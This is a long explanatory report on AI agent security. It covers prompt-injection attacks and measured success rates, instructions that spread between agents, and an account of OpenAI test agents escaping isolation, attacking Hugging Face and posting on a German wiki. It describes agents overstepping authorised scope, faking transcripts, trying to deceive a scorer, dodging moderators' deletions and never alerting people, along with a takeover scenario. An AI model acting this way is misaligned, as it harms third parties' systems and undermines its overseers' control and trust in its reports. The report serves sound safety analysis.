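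In most software, programmers can keep commands apart from data. A shop's website can send its database the command "find this customer" separately from the customer's name, so the database won't run a command that someone types into the name box. A language model, however, receives its operator's request and a stranger's text in the same sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's part more weight, which makes a model less likely to obey commands in the stranger's text but does not rule it out.

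*Agents of Chaos*, a live laboratory study from February 2026, calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, not a fixable bug. OpenAI had said much the same two months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

Agents need some of the instructions in incoming text, so a filter that removed them all would not solve the problem. If a landlord emails to ask for the rent by Friday, a good assistant should notice and perhaps pay. Whether it should pay depends on who sent the email and what the operator wants, and the agent has to judge both from text that a fraudster could have written. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the problem to phishing, in which fake emails trick people.

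Even an agent's own notes can mislead it. According to a report that Willison describes, OpenAI caught some of its models, during training, planting prompt injections in the summaries an agent writes when its text grows too long for the model to read.

The damage depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose an agent that pays a small firm's bills reads an invoice with a hidden request to send the customer list to an outside address. The theft needs all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent must be able to open the customer list, read documents written by outsiders, and send data outside the firm. An agent that lacks only the last ability may try to obey the request, but it cannot leak the list.

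Operators can easily grant all three without noticing, because an ordinary email account holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends mail to anyone. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline for developers, allows an unsupervised agent only two of three similar powers. But the trifecta describes data theft, and other kinds of harm don't require all three. If an agent has a shell, a stranger's message can make it delete its operator's files without sending any data out.

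### A harmless request to strangers' agents

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a test on agents that belonged to other people. The team, which works for a security company, published posts on Moltbook that led agents to open a web page it controlled. The page only recorded visits, and in less than a week it received more than 1,600 from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

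This is good evidence that a stranger's post can make an agent act outside Moltbook, not just reply. It does not show how often agents obey such posts, because nobody knows how many read them and ignored them. A thousand is about 0.5% of the 185,000 active agents that Garcia and colleagues counted, but most of those agents probably never saw the posts, which spam pushed out of view within five to ten minutes. The number of agents is also uncertain, because a laptop that moves between home and office has two addresses and several agents in one building may share one.

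The test also provides little evidence of how agents would respond to more harmful requests. Opening a link is ordinary for an agent with a browser, and agents would presumably refuse a request for passwords more often. In preliminary trials on its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, Zenity Labs found that the agents mostly ignored crude injections.

However, opening a page can be risky. The page exposes the agent to more of a stranger's text, and the request for it can send information to whoever runs the site. An attacker could try to lead an agent from a harmless step to a harmful one. Zenity Labs stopped at the harmless step, so nobody knows how many of those agents would have gone further.

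### Six agents, twenty researchers, two weeks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira of Northeastern University and colleagues tried harmful requests on their own agents. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a shell on its own virtual machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The published logs cover three weeks because the team ran another experiment afterwards.

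One agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a fictional man's personal details. When a researcher who was not Jarvis's owner asked for a social security number contained in one email, Jarvis refused. When he made the more ordinary request for the whole email, Jarvis sent it without removing the social security number, bank account or medical details.

Another agent, Ash, agreed to keep a secret for a researcher, who then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. The researcher approved, and Ash wiped its email software and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software. In a team, a false report like this could do further damage because other agents may rely on it.

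A third failure involved other agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules for its Discord server, kept in a document he could still edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but always complied after he reworded the instruction. It removed people from the server and wrote emails to another agent, Flux, intended to get it to shut down. It also shared the document with a third agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

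The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them. It also refused when he put similar instructions in an image, and when he made more than 14 attempts to claim false authority. Jarvis, which had given away the bank details, refused to change the account number in a stored email, no matter what the researcher argued.

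Two agents, Doug and Mira, helped each other by discussing a researcher's request, though nobody had told them to. The researcher had asked both to move a file, and only Mira had done it. When the agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher seemed to be probing their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. But the team found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept it in later sessions.

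On another occasion, a man falsely claimed in an email to be the agents' owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents were right to reject the email, but they had checked his story by asking that same Discord account. If the story had been true, the impostor would have answered them. Agreement between two agents adds little safety when both rely on the same faulty check.

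The study looked for failures and did not estimate how often they happen. One example proves that an agent can leak a bank account number, but the team did not record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a rate. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels. A careful operator could have prevented several of these failures by following that advice, though an agent that joins Moltbook reads strangers' text anyway. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents seldom used their heartbeats to pursue goals.

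### Skills, advice and objections

A malicious skill is more dangerous than a hostile post because an agent loads a skill to follow it. The operator has chosen to install the file, so the attacker does not have to persuade the model to take a stranger's instructions seriously. Any code in the skill may also run with the agent's access to files and passwords. The malicious skills that Permiso and Koi found on ClawHub, which installed malware or stole data, are therefore a more direct threat than most of what agents read on Moltbook. Schmotz and colleagues, cited in *Agents of Chaos*, found that even very simple injections in skill files could make agents leak data.

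Such a skill usually reaches a new machine because a person installs it. It would spread between agents if they recommended skills to one another and installed them without being asked, so it matters how agents respond to advice. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that 18.4% of the posts contained language that might prompt an agent to act. These posts drew slightly less approval than other posts, and a larger share of their replies were warnings. Manik and Wang interpret this as a sign that agents had begun to regulate one another without a moderator.

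Manik and Wang counted a post towards the 18.4% if it contained a word or phrase from a list including "use", "run", "should" and "how to", so harmless advice would count too. They also identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky". Those words are more likely to appear in a discussion of computer commands than in a discussion of consciousness, whether or not anyone is enforcing a norm.

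Warnings may also come too late. An agent that acts on a post as soon as it reads it will miss an objection that another agent writes an hour later. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out the advice. Doug's warning to Mira is better evidence that agents can protect one another, because it referred to something Mira had done.

### How often agents obey

The largest measurement comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, nearly all from 2025. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't mention it in its final answer to the user. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates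 ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rates are higher when they include harmful acts that the agent did not conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those cases. The most resistant models carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts. These higher rates are a better guide to the damage, because a deleted file is lost even if the agent admits deleting it.

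In other ways the contest exaggerated the danger. Contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while someone posting on Moltbook has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper limit for single-message attacks. But the averages include many clumsy attempts, and a real attacker would reuse the best ones. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Running agents on many different models therefore protects a network less than it might seem.

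Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. In a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that nearly all attempts fail in some situations, while a few are enough in others.

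The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, was much easier to attack in some settings than in others. VentureBeat reports that it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. An agent that visits Moltbook six times a day gives attackers about 180 chances a month.

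The best models have continued to improve. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the lowest rate recorded so far on an external test by Gray Swan. Gray Swan has repeated its contest with newer models, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But OpenClaw users choose their own models, and many choose cheap or old ones. *INFUSE* (2026), an October test of 19 models from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4, found that attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average. A network will contain some agents that run the best models and others that run cheap or old ones, and an attacker who posts publicly needs only some of them to obey.

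### From one agent to the next

A harmful instruction is a local problem unless the agent that obeys it passes it on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated a prompt that copied itself between AI applications in a laboratory. Two 2026 studies tested newer models and reached rather different conclusions about the danger.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) paired an agent that carried a self-copying instruction with one that did not, let them exchange messages, and wiped both conversations. If the second agent had saved the instruction in its files, the researchers then paired it with a new agent. They used an automated search to find wordings that spread. The instructions ranged from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files.

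Agents passed the instruction on in 55% of meetings when they had saved it in a file that their model reads at the start of every session. When the instruction was in some other file, they passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. At the 55% rate, an instruction keeps spreading if each agent meets two new ones, because each agent then passes it to an average of 1.1 others.

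Results varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass anything on and warned its partners instead, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Harmful instructions generally spread less well than harmless ones. Agents with no task of their own were easier to infect than busy ones, which often got distracted and forgot to pass the instruction on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Some agents with this warning even persuaded infected partners to delete the instruction.

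Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a private copy of Moltbook, where the same search found nothing that spread through posts alone. The agents trusted a public feed less than a direct message, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction. The researchers also identified several attempts on the real Moltbook, but found none that spread very successfully.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is more worrying because it describes how an instruction can spread between assistants that never talk to one another. In simulated offices and households, people asked their OpenClaw assistants to read and write documents, which they then shared. The researchers planted an instruction in one document. An assistant that read it could store the instruction in its memory and later write it into a new document, which a colleague's assistant would read. In the table, step 1 is the first assistant to pick up the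 instruction, and step 2 is one that picks it up from that assistant's document.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs reaching step 2 | Runs reaching step 4 | Assistants reached in larger simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% |

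The larger simulations had 30 assistants and began with three planted documents. Assistants infected early each passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. But 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the spread. One document written by a DeepSeek assistant was still infecting new readers 41 time steps later.

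In this version of the attack, between 96% and 100% of infected assistants also sent users' documents to a server that the attacker controlled. This happened regardless of the goal an assistant had stored, so the attack did harm even when the goal was as trivial as a preference for Coca-Cola.

That server is also the attack's main weakness. If an operator lets an assistant contact only approved sites, the attack loses its most reliable way of copying itself, and the assistants have to reproduce the instruction from memory, which they do badly. A simple program that checked new memories for instructions from anyone other than the user caught every infected one, though it also flagged 4 of 24 uninfected ones. By default, OpenClaw neither restricted which sites an assistant could contact nor checked new memories this way.

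Every simulation used copies of a single model, and the researchers tailored the wording to that model, so an attack would probably spread less far in an office whose agents run on different models. Developing the attack was also expensive. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports 4,002 test jobs before the attack worked well enough on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 because of the cost. Luna had looked almost as resistant at a similar stage, so a larger budget might have produced a working attack on Grok 4.6 too.

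## Do isolated agents organise themselves? The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI made contact with one another on their own, whereas researchers had connected the agents in the laboratory studies of spreading instructions. OpenAI had meant to keep tens of thousands of agents apart during a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

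The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main channel and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts show what an agent read, how it reasoned and what it did next, a combination that no study of Moltbook had.

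### A test for agents working alone

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI runs the test to find out how well its models can hack, so it switches off some of the safeguards in the models it offers customers. Every agent worked in its own sandbox, which was supposed to cut it off from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

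Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The test's developers estimate that this unintended problem affects 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

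All the sandboxes could reach one internal server, which supplied software packages for agents to install. Agents could see each other's activity on it. On the evening of 8 July, one agent had concluded that its task was impossible when it noticed others using the server. It created a folder there whose name was a request for help. Other agents saw the name and replied with folders of their own. The first agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

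OpenAI's agents had done something like this before. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first such note to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message asking for a protein database it could not reach. Other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI accidentally erased that first message board in early July, when it rebuilt the server after heavy traffic from agents crashed it.

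### From a request for help to an attack

The table follows Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, with times in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests, using the rebuilt server |
| 8 July | At about 23:00 PHASEONE10841 posts its request for help |
| 9 July | Agents work out how to produce the flag for any task, break into another company's application and use it to reach the internet more freely |
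| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, and shares them |
| 11 July | At about 04:40 the same agent gets a Hugging Face server to hand over private data; hundreds of agents switch to the attack; at about 16:00 another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running |
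| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

Many agents stopped at once on 12 July, so the attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Nobody knows why so many stopped together. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, because none of the agents had mentioned that their time was about to run out.

The channel grew to 53 agents in its first three hours and to 76 after six. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Agents with impossible tasks came across the messages while searching the same server for a way to cheat, so the channel, unlike a planted instruction, did not need agents to pass it on. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

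At most about 6% of the agents found the channel, assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" could mean. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the channel during the main phase of the attack took part in the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

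When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. It thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model without any, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the agents being identified. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls it an "accidental cyberattack". Hugging Face could not have told from its own servers whether the attack was accidental or deliberate.

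Safeguards on commercial models also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. They blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands, so its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, which they ran on their own machines.

### The agents already had the answers

The agents could cheat without Hugging Face. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how the test generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had also read the research paper about the test and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. An agent that had even seen its flag considered itself "poisoned", since the scorer might notice where the flag first appeared in the transcript.

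As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never added such a check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed. But an agent could not easily test the belief for the others, because the system shut each agent down once it had submitted an answer.

So hundreds of agents worked on deceptive ways to pass a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some to tamper with the grading, and others to alter the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find there records of earlier attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked.

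To study motives, the investigators had an AI model read and label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, though nobody checked the labels carefully. The model found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, while 25 had orders from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%.

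OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The accounts differ only slightly, because some agents may have wanted other agents' solutions as clues to the scorer. But the difference matters for prevention, because keeping answers off the internet would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

### Who handed out the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so it could take over. The new agent became the main coordinator of the cheating research. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those in the channel while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

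Agents other than the coordinator led the attack on Hugging Face, including the one that had first run commands on the company's servers, and they assigned the rest to separate "lanes". The coordinator helped once the attack was under way, because it was looking for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When the agents it sent found none, it seemed to lose interest.

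The agents also developed rules for working with shared equipment. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposed action, and they made an "owner" responsible for each job. In one team, only the owner was supposed to replace a modified program that the team kept on the server. The program disappeared and the owner did not answer. A teammate considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the program missing, and recalled an earlier case in which an agent had waited and then acted. The teammate announced a countdown, saw no veto and uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

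On Moltbook, researchers could seldom tell whether agents had copied a custom or arrived at it separately. The transcripts from OpenAI make it possible to tell, most clearly with mailboxes, which agents invented at least twice and then copied. On 9 July an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. Five hours later a different agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. Later, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

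Anyone could post in the channel under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action by mistake. In response, some agents began to sign their messages. Each published a key that others could use to check whether two messages came from the same sender. As with A2A's signed cards, this didn't show whether the sender was trustworthy.

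Agents began signing messages only on the last day that the investigators covered. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they signed 429 messages by the end of that day, less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 messages in the channel. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the experiments could ruin the task of the agent that tried them. For example, an agent might crash its own target program to find out whether the server would replace it with an easier version. If the server didn't, the agent could not get the original back. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer got permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

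Another agent promised to take part, then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter urged it to keep its word, arguing that the agent was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone through with the experiment.

Many of the agents that made these sacrifices thought they had little to lose, because they had little time left or expected to fail anyway. The agent that had first proposed leaving a script behind to report on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it had decided that the risk to its task was greater than the value to the group. But another agent, which also believed it was poisoned, agreed to end its run with a very large budget unspent after others told it to sacrifice itself at once.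 The group was wrong about the scorer, and the flag alone would have been enough to pass, so the agents that made these sacrifices gave up much more than they thought.

### Where coordination broke down

Not all the rules worked. One agent announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and called the culprit reckless or malign. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were posting updates so often that they blocked everyone else's queue, and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

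The agents also made overconfident predictions. Their sandboxes sometimes restarted without warning, and they hoped to use a restart to load the modified programs. After seeing a few restarts, one agent announced that they came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next. Other agents soon proved it wrong. The agents did better after a volunteer tried to force a restart and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, they were warning everyone not to repeat it.

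Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran. That is plausible, since agents continued work that others had left unfinished and learned from experiments that ended the run of the agent that tried them. But nobody has tested this by running the same model on the same tasks without a channel. The group also fell short of its main aims. By 13 July it had learned only the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and the investigators found no sign that it had substituted an easier program or rewritten past records.

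Its most wasteful mistake was to believe in the transcript check at all. Most of the agents were copies of one model that drew the same wrong conclusion from the same paper, and newcomers read about the check in the channel before forming their own view. PHASEONE10841 included the check in the handover to its successor. Hammond and colleagues had warned that copies of one model may share a blind spot, and this one wasted several days of the attackers' effort.

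### What the agents wrote about crossing the line

The agents often recognised that OpenAI had not authorised what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample the investigators checked, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

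Messages from other agents could overcome such doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that set out to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. The message contained no hidden instruction or technical trick.

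Some agents refused to take part. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to consent or veto. An agent heavily involved in the attack vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The agent that had proposed the email obeyed. The agents applied some ethical rules, but very unevenly, since they rejected an email asking for access while they were breaking into the company's servers.

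None of them alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. They dropped the idea because reporting was not their task or because they saw no easy way to do it, and they did not look for one. The objectors in Google DeepMind's mathematics trial had an official message board and used it. Giving agents an obvious place to object may therefore help, although the two cases also differed in their models, tasks and instructions.

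In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent faked results so that the record did not match what it had done. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. The agents wrote constantly about fooling the automated scorer and very rarely about fooling people, so the transcripts only weakly support CBS News's description of them as hiding their tracks from human researchers. A false record can still mislead people, whatever its purpose.

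OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. This is consistent with the finding of 96 faked transcripts only if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, a point neither report explains.

### How much one incident can show

Nobody told the agents to organise themselves in July, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. OpenAI believes the model extended this habit to situations where it had no such tool, and that training then rewarded the results. Serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. Part of the model's training also took place while the earlier message board existed. A model without this history might have ignored the folder names, or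 read them and gone back to its task.

The reduced safeguards also mattered. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and harness of OpenAI's commercial products. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, but OpenAI was testing its own products, and the result does not cover agents that people build on a bare model with their own instructions.

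OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents to occur together. Each of these is fairly common in ordinary work. The agent that left the first note in May was missing a file, a common problem in office work, and was not taking a hacking test. The attack was mostly the work of one model on one kind of task, but the habit behind it had already appeared on other kinds of task.

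OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover only 26 June to 13 July, and would leave out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether there had been similar incidents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

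The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. The same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied.

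These problems most affect the counts of motives, which depend on an AI model's interpretation of another model's reasoning. The evidence for the messages and the break-in is much stronger. The investigators read many of the messages directly, and Hugging Face's own records confirm the break-in. When the investigators had the model trace 100 random messages, it linked 99 to an agent in their collection, so they probably did not miss a large part of the activity.

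### A step towards takeover, a tribe, or a badly run test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in an essay that week. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. In the cheating publicly known six months earlier, a typical agent edited a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she imagines, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps building stronger models, which join the operation, and gives them more and more of its work. Eventually the agents control the company, and governments depend on what it makes. She expects leading agents to be capable of setting up the hidden operation by about the end of February 2027.

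The July incident contained several of the ingredients. Agents worked towards a goal that outlasted any one of them, handed over to successors and researched ways to falsify records. But they made little effort to hide from people, and their goal was to pass a test. The coordinator became less interested in Hugging Face once the company's systems seemed useless for passing it, which counts against the idea that these agents were seeking power for its own sake. Cotra accepts that the agents were not trying hard to be secretive, but replies that they easily could have been. This is the weakest step in her argument, because faking a few results that nobody was looking for is much easier than hiding for months from people who are searching.

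Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, concludes more broadly that "humans are much worse than AI systems at coordinating". The agents' speed supports this claim, since they started as strangers and built a working division of labour within a day, but the 40-second veto, the ignored requests to pause and the days spent on an imaginary scorer do not support it.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than a swarm. He uses "swarm" more narrowly than most writers on AI, for groups such as flocks of birds in which each member reacts only to its neighbours. He defines a tribe as having shared norms, ideals for which its members make sacrifices, and institutions that outlast them. He finds all three in the July records. He considers a tribe a more powerful form of collective intelligence than a swarm,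 and one that may work against people.

The copied mailboxes and the appeal to an earlier case fit Morris's description well. The institutions were less developed than he suggests, because few of the 1,200 agents signed anything. The incident he attributes to impersonators also began at least partly with an agent's honest mistake. Morris writes that the behaviour emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as in human evolution. OpenAI's account of the training makes that doubtful, because a model that learned from human writing and was then rewarded for collaborating did not need to go through those steps.

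Others mainly blame bad engineering. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out that OpenAI turned off the safety mechanisms, then gave the agents tasks with no answer and no way to quit. It prefers the term "off leash" to "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, blames inadequate scoring and a leaky test environment. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* calls the real explanation of the swarms "relatively mundane".

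This is the best account of why the incident began. The unsolved tasks dominated the channel, and without a shared server the agents would have had nowhere to leave the first message. GPT-5.6 Sol still had the safety training of the public version, and some agents refused, so Cybernetic Forests goes too far in claiming that OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms. The engineering explanation is also incomplete. An impossible task explains why an agent looks for a way to cheat, but not why it uses its remaining budget to help agents with other tasks, or treats a stranger's GO as permission.

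Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes a middle position. He told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve the task. The transcripts support this, since many of the agents wrote that it was unacceptable and then joined in.

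## Do test environments keep agents away from real systems?

Some critics blamed the Hugging Face attack on a leaky test environment, and a tighter one might well have prevented it. A tighter environment would have done less to prevent three other incidents between May and July 2026, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. In those incidents, agents being tested wrote thousands of messages on a German wiki, broke into an Australian government website and tried to deceive the maintainers of a piece of free software.

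### What a sandbox leaves open

An agent under test usually runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The testers decide separately whether the agent can reach their other computers, the internet, or services that other agents also use. So "sandboxed" can describe an agent that cannot load any web page, or one that cannot touch its developer's files but can open an account on a stranger's website. Shared services are easy to overlook, as with the software server where the Hugging Face attackers met.

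An agent with read-only internet access can still send information out, because opening a page means sending the site an address, which the site may record. Addresses often contain text that the visitor has chosen, such as a search term, so the agent can leave a few words in the site's log. By convention, opening a page should never change it, but some old sites make an edit when a visitor opens an address of the right form. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, thinks OpenAI naively assumed that every site follows this convention.

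Testers can keep agents' page requests from reaching outside sites by giving the agents a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI did for those that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. But a stored copy goes out of date and usually cannot answer queries to a live database, so it is a poor substitute for tasks that involve looking up statistics.

A test can also direct an agent to a real system by accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta told one of its models to hack into a fictitious company in an internal test environment, and that the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name.

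### A message board on a German wiki

In August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and several colleagues searched the internet for traces of AI agents. They found thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September.

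In Willison's timeline, agents posted test links on another wiki's practice page on 11 May and began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. On 16 June activity jumped, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June they had noticed that someone was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. There was a last burst of activity on 1 and 2 July, about a different topic.

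Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several, so the number of names doesn't show how many agents there were.

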